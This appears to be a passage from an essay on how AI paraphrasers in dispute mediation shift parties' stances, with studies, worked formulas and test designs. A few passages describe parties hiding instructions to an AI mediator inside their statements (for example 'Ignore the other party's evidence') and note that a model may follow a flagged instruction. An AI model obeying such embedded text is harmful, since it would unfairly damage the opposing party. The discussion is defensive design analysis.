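| Three rewrites, ν = 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Originals, more moderate brother | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| One rewrite, ν = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The gap between the parties also shrinks, wherever the neutral point lies. After three rewrites, it is about half its original size. A mediator might conclude that the siblings nearly agree and offer a compromise that both reject.

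The last two rows show that the rewriting can be unfair even when the neutral point is in the exact centre. The brother is willing to compromise and starts at 0.4. The pull towards 0.5 lowers the sibling's stance by 0.08 but raises the brother's by only 0.02, so the midpoint falls from 0.65 to 0.62. In general, the midpoint moves by (1 − *m*) times its distance from ν. It stays the same only if it starts at ν, so a centrist paraphraser is even-handed only between parties who are equally far from the centre.

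The pull weakens a strong statement by a fifth whether the party is sincere or exaggerating. Someone might defend it as a limit on exaggeration, because a party can gain by demanding more than they really want if the mediator splits the difference, and the pull reduces that gain by a fifth. But it also gives an advantage to parties who know how the system works. With ν = 0.5, a sibling who wanted the mediator to read 0.9 would have to write at 1.0, and one who had never heard of the paraphraser wouldn't know to do so.

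The formula describes a model that moderates stances, but the British writers' paragraphs became more extreme on average. A value of *m* above 1 would represent that change, though Tsirtsis and colleagues don't consider such values in this formula. With *m* = 1.2 and ν = 0.5, stances of 0.9 and 0.4 become 0.98 and 0.38, and the midpoint rises to 0.68. Sharpening would therefore help the sibling, whereas softening helps the brother in the same dispute. An operator would have to know whether its paraphraser softens or sharpens stances before it could predict who benefits.

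A mediator could follow inheritance law, look for trades between the parties' priorities or judge whose reasons are better instead of splitting at the midpoint. One that gives unequal shares only for a serious grievance might ignore a fall from 0.90 to 0.82, or it might decide that the grievance is no longer serious enough and return to equal shares.

The straight line is a simplification too. For their simulations on real network data, Tsirtsis and colleagues replaced it with curves estimated from actual rewrites. The tilt they measured also varied by topic, so a neutral point estimated for gun control could not be relied on in a dispute over what children owe their parents.

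### What the formula leaves out

Suppose the paraphraser kept both parties' positions but replaced the sibling's appeal to duty with an appeal to contribution. The brother's receipts don't answer the charge that he abandoned their father, but they would be good evidence in a dispute about contribution. Changing the moral frame of one party's statement can therefore strengthen the other party's case, even if the other party's statement stays the same.

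Rewriting can also hurt a party whose case rests on the words that are removed. Suppose the sibling adds, "At the funeral he called me a leech in front of everyone." The insult is the brother's, and the sibling quotes it as evidence of how he behaved. A paraphraser instructed to remove abuse might return "There was tension between the siblings at the funeral," which omits both the insult and the fact that only the brother delivered it. The brother's own submission is polite and loses nothing, so the rule against abusive language would protect him at the sibling's expense.

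This matters more when the conduct is more serious. In *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation*, Cobb analysed 30 community mediation sessions led by human mediators and tracked what happened to stories of violence as each session went on. In 80% of the sessions where such stories came up, the discussion moved from the language of rights to the language of needs.

A claim of right identifies a victim, the person who did the harm and the harm itself, all of which can disappear when the claim is restated as a need, since anyone can have a need without having been wronged. "He had no right to hit me" might become "you need to feel safe at home", which a mediator can address with an agreement about who visits when. Cobb calls this process domestication and argues that it erases any morality that competes with mediation's own. She also describes relationships being recast as economic arrangements,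 which is close to what the paraphraser did in the siblings' case.

The 80% figure depends on Cobb's own theory of what counts as a violence story and what counts as domesticating one, so another analyst might get a different figure. But her sessions took place around 1990, long before language models, so the models can't be the only reason moral accusations get lost.

### How human mediators restate what people say

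Reframing is an ordinary part of a mediator's work. *Bridging the Theory and Practice Gap* lists it, along with control of the process and pressure to settle, as a way mediators exercise power. Cobb and Rifkin, who interviewed 15 mediators, treat neutrality as something mediators practise by managing the parties' stories, rather than a quality they have. If they are right, comparing a biased paraphraser with a perfectly neutral person would hold it to a standard that human mediators don't meet.

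A recorded divorce case shows how much a restatement can affect mediation. In *Selective Facilitation*, a study of mediation in the United Kingdom, Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989) analysed about thirteen minutes of one session in detail. The couple, Paul and Hazel, had two small children, a family home and a second house they rented out. Paul wanted to sell both houses so that each of them could buy another home. Hazel wanted to stay in the family home.

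The mediator kept returning to a different solution, in which Hazel would keep the family home and Paul would take the rented house. She asked whether he could live there, whether he could evict the tenants, and whether he would regard one property each as an equal division. She never explored Paul's proposal in the same way. Greatbatch and Dingwall call this selective facilitation, because the mediator creates opportunities to discuss one outcome and not the other, without openly saying which she prefers.

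Paul had proposed selling the family home. But when he worried about how the children would be affected if Hazel struggled to run it, the mediator restated his position as "you're not proposing to take their home away." To reject this, Paul would have had to present himself as a father evicting his children. He answered "not really", then added that keeping the house would put a tremendous strain on things. Soon afterwards he pointed out that he had nowhere of his own to live.

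Greatbatch and Dingwall picked the case to show what a mediator can do while still appearing neutral. They don't call the mediator unethical. Her interventions supported Hazel, who would normally count as the weaker party, and arguably the children too. The researchers also don't claim that the couple would have reached a different outcome if the mediator had explored a sale. They found mediators repeatedly favouring particular outcomes in the 45 sessions they had recorded, but those sessions covered only fifteen cases and three mediators.

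The mediator's restatement was at least as slanted as many of the paraphrases researchers have collected from models. But Paul heard it as she spoke, and because she had phrased it as a summary of his view, he had to confirm or deny it. He managed to correct part of it. Later she offered to send both parties and their solicitors a written summary, which would have given him another chance to disagree.

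A chance to object may protect people less than it seems to. Paul could not have contradicted the mediator without looking like a bad parent. Garcia, Vise and Whitaker write in *Disputing Neutrality* that people who think a mediator is biased rarely tell the mediator, and very rarely during the hearing. They could study such a complaint only because one happened to occur in a small-claims hearing they had videotaped for other research.

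Human mediators can also reframe a statement when its author isn't present. It is standard for them to meet with each party separately, and a mediator who has just heard the sibling's accusation might tell the brother only that "there are some hurt feelings about the last few years." The sibling never hears that version, so this is much closer to what a paraphraser does. But the mediator has heard the original accusation and can consider it when suggesting a settlement, even after deciding not to repeat it.

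### A change that neither side can hear

Both parties' statements are rewritten before the mediator reads them. The mediator could weigh each statement fairly and still produce a biased proposal, because the bias would already be in the text it receives. Testing only the mediator for fairness would therefore miss the problem.

The parties can't easily spot a bad paraphrase either, because each knows what they wrote and what the mediator proposed, but not what the mediator read. If the offer is disappointing, the sibling can't tell from the proposal alone whether the cause was a bad paraphrase, a harsh mediator or a weak case. Paul, by contrast, knew exactly which of the mediator's words he disagreed with.

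The slant also has no purpose that anyone could defend. Paul's mediator could have explained that she wanted to spare two small children a move, and someone could have argued with her. A paraphraser that pulls stances towards 0.6 does so whichever party is weaker, perhaps without anyone having chosen that number. If a platform uses the same paraphraser for every dispute, it applies the same pull to all of them, whereas human mediators' different preferences may partly cancel out over many cases. However, a bias that repeats across thousands of disputes is easier to find in the records than one mediator's habit. The operator has those records, including the original and rewritten versions of every submission, but the siblings don't.

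The paraphraser may change even an objection before the mediator reads it. Suppose the sibling rejects the offer of 55% and writes, "This was never about money. He left Dad to die without him." If the paraphraser rewrites replies as well as submissions, the mediator may read, "The sibling feels that non-financial contributions deserve more weight." It responds sensibly to that sentence by raising the offer to 60%. The sibling, who doesn't know about the rewrite, concludes that the mediator understood the accusation and offered more money in response.

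## Checking and limiting the drift

The sibling who received the higher offer never saw the sentence that prompted it. The simplest safeguard is to show each party the rewrite of their own statement and let them correct it before the mediator reads it.

### Asking the author to approve the rewrite

Röttger and colleagues let their writers edit the text, but the writers mostly left it alone. The editing rate was 23% overall and below 30% for every model and every kind of input.

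Yet the same writers objected to some of the models' changes. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average acceptance was 80.8 for AI making their writing seem clearer but only 35.0 for AI making their political stance seem more extreme. Either they did not know that AI could do this, or they knew and thought the clearer prose was worth it.

A second study tested the first explanation with 669 new writers. Most of them had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing the model's paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. The warnings mentioned unwelcome changes (for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme), welcome changes, or both. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI version in 57.8% of cases, and none of the warnings significantly changed either rate.

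Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers accept these paragraphs. But the warnings only described what AI tends to do, so writers still had to find any exaggeration in the paragraph on the screen. Highlighting the place where "shameful" became "may not reflect" might work better, but the study didn't test anything like that. Each warning also went to fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect.

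Parties to a real dispute might read more closely. The British writers rated the importance of their topics at a median of 65 out of 100, and nothing depended on the result, whereas the sibling has half a house at stake. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more when the stakes are higher. The sibling would surely notice that "shameful" was gone, but could more easily miss that "most of the care" implies that the brother did the rest.

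Careful reading also protects only one side, because a party has reason to correct a rewrite that weakens their case but not one that strengthens it. If the paraphraser made the brother's hesitant complaint sound confident, the brother could approve the new version in good faith, and the sibling would never know it had changed.

Writers can keep control over rewording without losing its benefits. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive political conversation an assistant that suggested rewordings, which that person could accept, modify or ignore. The other person reported a better conversation, and neither person's policy positions changed. However, these results don't show whether the suggestions kept the writer's meaning.

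To stop parties from putting manipulation back into a rewrite, an operator could let them reject it and request another, but not edit it. A party could still keep rejecting versions until a flattering one appeared.

### Telling the model to preserve the stance

In a third study, Röttger and colleagues tried to fix the problem in the model's output. The study had 769 new writers and 2,543 readers, and the models always worked from the writer's bullet points. For one group of paragraphs, the researchers added 113 words to the prompt, explaining that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asking the model not to distort the writer's stance.

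Without the added instruction, readers rated the AI paragraphs 7.4 points more extreme than the writers' own, compared with 6.2 points with it. The reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the instruction may have helped a little or not at all.

An instruction worked better in the study by Belem and colleagues, where asking models to preserve certainty left increases and decreases roughly balanced. Those models had a complete sentence to follow, whereas a model working from bullet points has to decide how strongly to state most of what it writes, so an instruction may help it less. A model that paraphrases also has a complete text, so the British result may underestimate how much an instruction would help it. But the models in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* also had complete posts and a standing instruction to keep the user's meaning, and they still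 slanted the posts.

### Choosing among several rewrites

Reranking gave better results. The model writes several versions, and a program picks the one that seems closest to the writer's own position. Röttger and colleagues generated ten paragraphs from each set of bullet points and trained two reward models on the readers' ratings from their main study. One uses a finished paragraph to predict how readers would rate the writer's stance on a scale from 0 to 100. The other uses the bullet points to predict how readers would have rated the writer's stance from the paragraph the writer wrote unaided.

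If *p* is the first prediction and *b* the second, the program calculates how much more extreme the candidate is than the writer:

δ = |*p* − 50| − |*b* − 50|

The method scores each candidate by multiplying the absolute value of δ by 0.688 if the candidate is more extreme and by 0.448 if it is more moderate, then picks the candidate with the lowest score. The weights are the shares of writers in the main study who objected to each kind of distortion.

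As an invented example, suppose the writer's predicted stance is 70 and three candidates have predicted stances of 67, 72 and 80. Their results are 1.34, 1.38 and 6.88. The program picks the candidate at 67, although the one at 72 is closer to the writer, because it penalizes exaggeration more than understatement.

Reranking cut the added extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. It worked even though the two models' predictions were off by 6.15 and 9.28 points on average, presumably because many of the errors cancelled out over hundreds of paragraphs, which would not happen for one party in one dispute.

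A paraphraser could avoid the larger of these errors. It has the party's full statement, so the first reward model could score that directly instead of someone having to predict the score from bullet points. The formula would also have to change, because it compares distances from the middle and so treats a paragraph at 30 as a perfect match for a writer at 70, who is on the opposite side. That probably mattered little when the bullet points made the writer's side plain, but models have reversed the position of many posts on topics such as gun control. Using |*p* − *b*| would penalize a reversal.

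Reranking also made writers less likely to prefer the AI paragraph to their own. They preferred it in 58.9% of cases without reranking and 48.8% with it. This is probably because readers judge several qualities from the same features of a text. Their ratings of extremity correlated with their ratings of confidence (0.60), clarity (0.52) and knowledge (0.28). Choosing less extreme paragraphs also removed about 27% of the perceived confidence and clarity that AI otherwise added, and 17% of the perceived knowledge. In general, the more strongly a quality correlated with extremity, the more of it was lost.

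A statement's clarity is hard to separate from its extremeness. In the sibling's dispute, "An equal split would be wrong" is both clearer and more extreme than "I can see why he'd want half, but it doesn't seem quite right to me". A program that selects the second sentence because it is more moderate also selects the vaguer one.

Röttger and colleagues expect this trade-off to give developers little incentive to make their writing assistants less distorting. A mediation service, by contrast, can require a rewrite that the parties find less attractive. It would still have to persuade them that a version that makes them sound less articulate is fairer to them.

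### Letting participants criticize the result

Participants can also criticize a text meant to represent the whole group's views, instead of approving a rewrite of their own words. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, typically in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

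Each member first writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best drafts, which the members then rank themselves. The members write criticisms of the winning statement, and the machine uses these to draft new statements for them to rank.

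Members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that had not received the criticisms. Members ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher, even after the researchers controlled for length.

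To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and group statement on a line running from "disagree" to "agree", using embeddings. They then treated each group statement as a weighted average of the minority's and the majority's positions:

statement = *w* × minority + (1 − *w*) × majority

On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority. The minority's weight *w* was also 0.29 for the first statements, and it rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. If a minority stood at 0.2 and a majority at 0.8, a weight of 0.29 would put the statement at 0.63, and 0.36 would put it at 0.58.

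So criticism moved the text towards the people it had served least well. But the measure captures only how far a statement leans to each side. A statement can move from 0.63 to 0.58 by becoming vaguer, without including any of the minority's reasons. Outside raters who compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view. In discussions that began with a disagreement, members' own support also grew more often for the majority view (29–32% of discussions) than for the minority view (20–26%).

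Later papers question what these results guarantee. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, point out that the minority has influence only on average, while the voting rule lets even a slight majority override everyone else. In their example, the machine generates 99 neutral statements that members regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, that statement wins. They propose a veto whose power grows with the size of the group using it. A group of 30% of the participants could block a statement if all its members preferred 70% of the alternatives to it.

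Approval is also hard to interpret. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that people can agree on a conclusion without sharing the reasoning behind it, so a popular statement may show real common ground or just wording that nobody minds. The aunt and the cousin could both endorse "a larger share for the carer", one because of a promise and the other because of a lost flat. To detect such cases, Flechtner uses an index that compares, for each pair of people, how similar their reasons are with how similar their preferred policies are. The index falls when the two similarities don't match. In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) suggest that participants may also have trusted the machine because they thought it was more objective than it was.

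In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the machine limits people to writing and rating opinions in private and puts too much weight on agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a common theme in such critiques is that people must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them, not just approve the final text.

In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), some of the machine's designers take up a similar idea. They warn that the model that predicts members' rankings may misread people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English, and they suggest showing participants its predictions so that they can correct them. In mediation, the sibling might see "Your main concern: recognition of your contribution" and change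 it to "my brother's failure to look after our father".

This kind of correction works only if the party sees a text that shows how the system has understood them, and their correction reaches the mediator in their own words. A sanitizing paraphraser doesn't normally meet either condition. If it rewrites corrections too, "He left Dad to die without him" can become a remark about non-financial contributions, as it did in the siblings' case. But if corrections are passed on unchanged, a party can hide an instruction to the mediator inside one.

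### Rewriting less

An operator could also limit the drift by changing fewer of the parties' words. No published experiment appears to have compared the possible designs in mediation, so the table lists the expected effects of each.

| Design | Drift it would prevent | Manipulation it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Delete suspect passages and mark the gaps | New wording and invented reasons | Anything in the passages that remain |
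| Flag suspect passages but leave them in | All changes to the text | Everything, if the mediator ignores the flags |
| Rewrite the rest but quote moral claims verbatim | Softened verdicts and substituted values | Manipulation phrased as a moral claim |
| Give the mediator both versions | Complete loss of the original | Everything in the original |

Deletion works best for hidden instructions, because a sentence such as "Ignore the other party's evidence" has no legitimate content to preserve. It works less well for insults, because an insult that a party quotes, such as "leech", may be evidence. The mediator can at least see from the marked gap that something is missing, and the sibling can see exactly what was deleted.

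Flagging keeps the evidence but relies on the mediator to discount the flagged passage. A person may be able to set a threat aside, but a language model receives an instruction in the passage and the warning about it in the same text, and may still follow the instruction.

Verbatim quotation helped preserve moral judgments in news summaries, but using it here requires first identifying which sentences are moral claims. "My brother lives ten minutes away" has no moral vocabulary, so a paraphraser might rewrite it as a neutral fact about where he lives, even if the speaker meant it as a moral claim. The paraphraser would leave "It would be immoral for any mediator to give me less than the whole house" unchanged because it looks like a moral claim, even though its purpose is to pressure the mediator.

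A mediator given both the original and the paraphrase could in principle notice that "shameful" had become "may not reflect", but it might miss this, since some models are poor at detecting small changes of meaning. It would also read every manipulative sentence that the paraphraser had removed, so the operator would be paying for a paraphraser that gave almost no protection.

A more cautious arrangement would show only the paraphrases to the mediator that makes the offer. A second copy of the mediator could draft an offer from the originals, and a person could review the case if the two offers differed by more than a set amount. The reviewer would have to compare the originals with the paraphrases to find the cause, because the paraphraser could have either removed manipulation or added drift.

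### A test with matched statements

An operator can measure drift before the system handles real disputes, using pairs of statements from opposite sides that match as closely as possible in strength, length and tone. For example, one statement could be "An equal split would be shameful. He left Dad alone" and the other "An unequal split would be shameful. You kept me from Dad."

The first half of the test measures the shift from original to rewrite, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did. In their study, the two sides sometimes differed in style, as when supporters of atheism used mockery, so a tilt toward one side could come from its style. Matched pairs largely remove this difference. The statements should contain no manipulation, so that any change in stance counts against the paraphraser.

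The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the operator writes 100 pairs about dividing a house, and human raters score each statement from 0 (equal halves) to 1 (a much larger share for the carer). People also paraphrase every statement, to show how much human rewording changes the scores.

| Side | Original | Person's paraphrase | Model's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
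| Their siblings | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The people's paraphrases move both sides 0.02 towards the middle. The model's paraphrases move the siblings' side by the same amount but the carers' side by 0.07. The tilt is the average of the two signed shifts, which is zero for the people and (−0.07 + 0.02) / 2 = −0.025 for the model.

Whether −0.025 could be due to chance depends on how much the pairs vary. If the tilt has a standard deviation of 0.10 across pairs, the standard error for 100 pairs is 0.10 / √100 = 0.01, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.045 to −0.005. With only 25 pairs, the interval would run from about −0.06 to +0.01, and the operator could not rule out an average tilt of zero.

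The second half of the test checks whether the tilt affects the proposals. The mediator reads each pair of originals in two separate runs and each pair of rewrites once. Suppose it gives the carers an average of 58.0% of the house in the first run, 57.8% in the second and 55.1% when it reads the rewrites. Repetition changes the average by 0.2 percentage points, and rewriting lowers it by 2.9 from the first run. On a house worth £300,000, that would cost the carer an average of £8,700.

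The operator should also count large changes in single disputes, because they may not show up in an average. If 9 of the 100 proposals differ by more than five points between the two runs on the originals, but 24 differ by that much after rewriting, the paraphraser is substantially changing some outcomes.

The two halves of the test can give different results. If the statements shift but the proposals don't, the current mediator isn't sensitive to the drift, though its replacement might be. If the proposals shift but the stance scores don't, the paraphraser has probably changed something the scores don't measure, such as the reason for a claim or the person blamed. Because matched pairs are equally far from the middle, the operator also needs some uneven pairs to detect the unfairness that arises when one party is more moderate than the other.

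To test whether the paraphraser reduces error overall, the operator could then add manipulation to one statement in each pair. Suppose the manipulation moves the proposal by 12 points when the mediator reads the originals and by 2 when it reads the rewrites, while drift from paraphrasing moves every proposal by 3. If a proportion *q* of real disputes contain manipulation, the average error is 12*q* without the paraphraser and 2*q* + 3 with it. The two are equal when *q* is 0.3, so the paraphraser would reduce the average error only if more than 30% of disputes contained manipulation. This rough calculation assumes that the errors from manipulation and drift add up, and that an error that rewards manipulation is no worse than one of the same size caused by drift.

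### Why a model judge may miss the drift

Human raters are slow and expensive, so an operator will be tempted to have a language model score the statements. If the model scored every text 0.05 too high, the error would cancel when the operator subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's. The harmful errors are those that affect the rewrites and the originals differently.

A judge trained on much the same text and ratings as the paraphraser might treat "an equal division may not reflect this contribution" as a firm objection, because it would phrase a firm objection the same way. In the invented test, it could score the carers' originals correctly at 0.85 but their rewrites at 0.83 instead of 0.78. The measured shift would then be −0.02, the same as for the human paraphrases, and the results would not show the tilt.

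Using another company's model as the judge may not solve this. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families expressed largely similar opinions, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping text. If those opinions affect how a model reads statements as well as how it rewrites them, the judge and the paraphraser will tend to err in the same direction. The researchers did not test whether this happens, but they avoided the risk by basing their classifiers on texts that people had labelled.

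Agreement among several model judges is weak reassurance for the same reason. Flechtner cites research in which model judges agreed with one another on superficial features while missing the quality that mattered. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that general-purpose models' ratings of summaries matched people's poorly. The paper's own judge, trained on human ratings, ranked five summarizing models in roughly the order that people did, with a correlation of 0.60 for representation, but five models are too few to be conclusive. Such a judge might help an operator choose between paraphrasers, but it would be a poor way to check one party's statement.

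The people who wrote the statements can provide a standard that doesn't depend on any model. Before a model rewrites the statements, each writer could answer a few questions, such as what share of the house would be fair, how serious the wrong was and who was to blame. Human readers who have seen only the rewrite would then answer the same questions as they think the writer would. Röttger and colleagues made a similar comparison when they checked readers' impressions against writers' descriptions of themselves. If the sibling blames the brother but most readers of the rewrite answer "nobody", the rewrite has lost the accusation, even if a model judge rates it as faithful.
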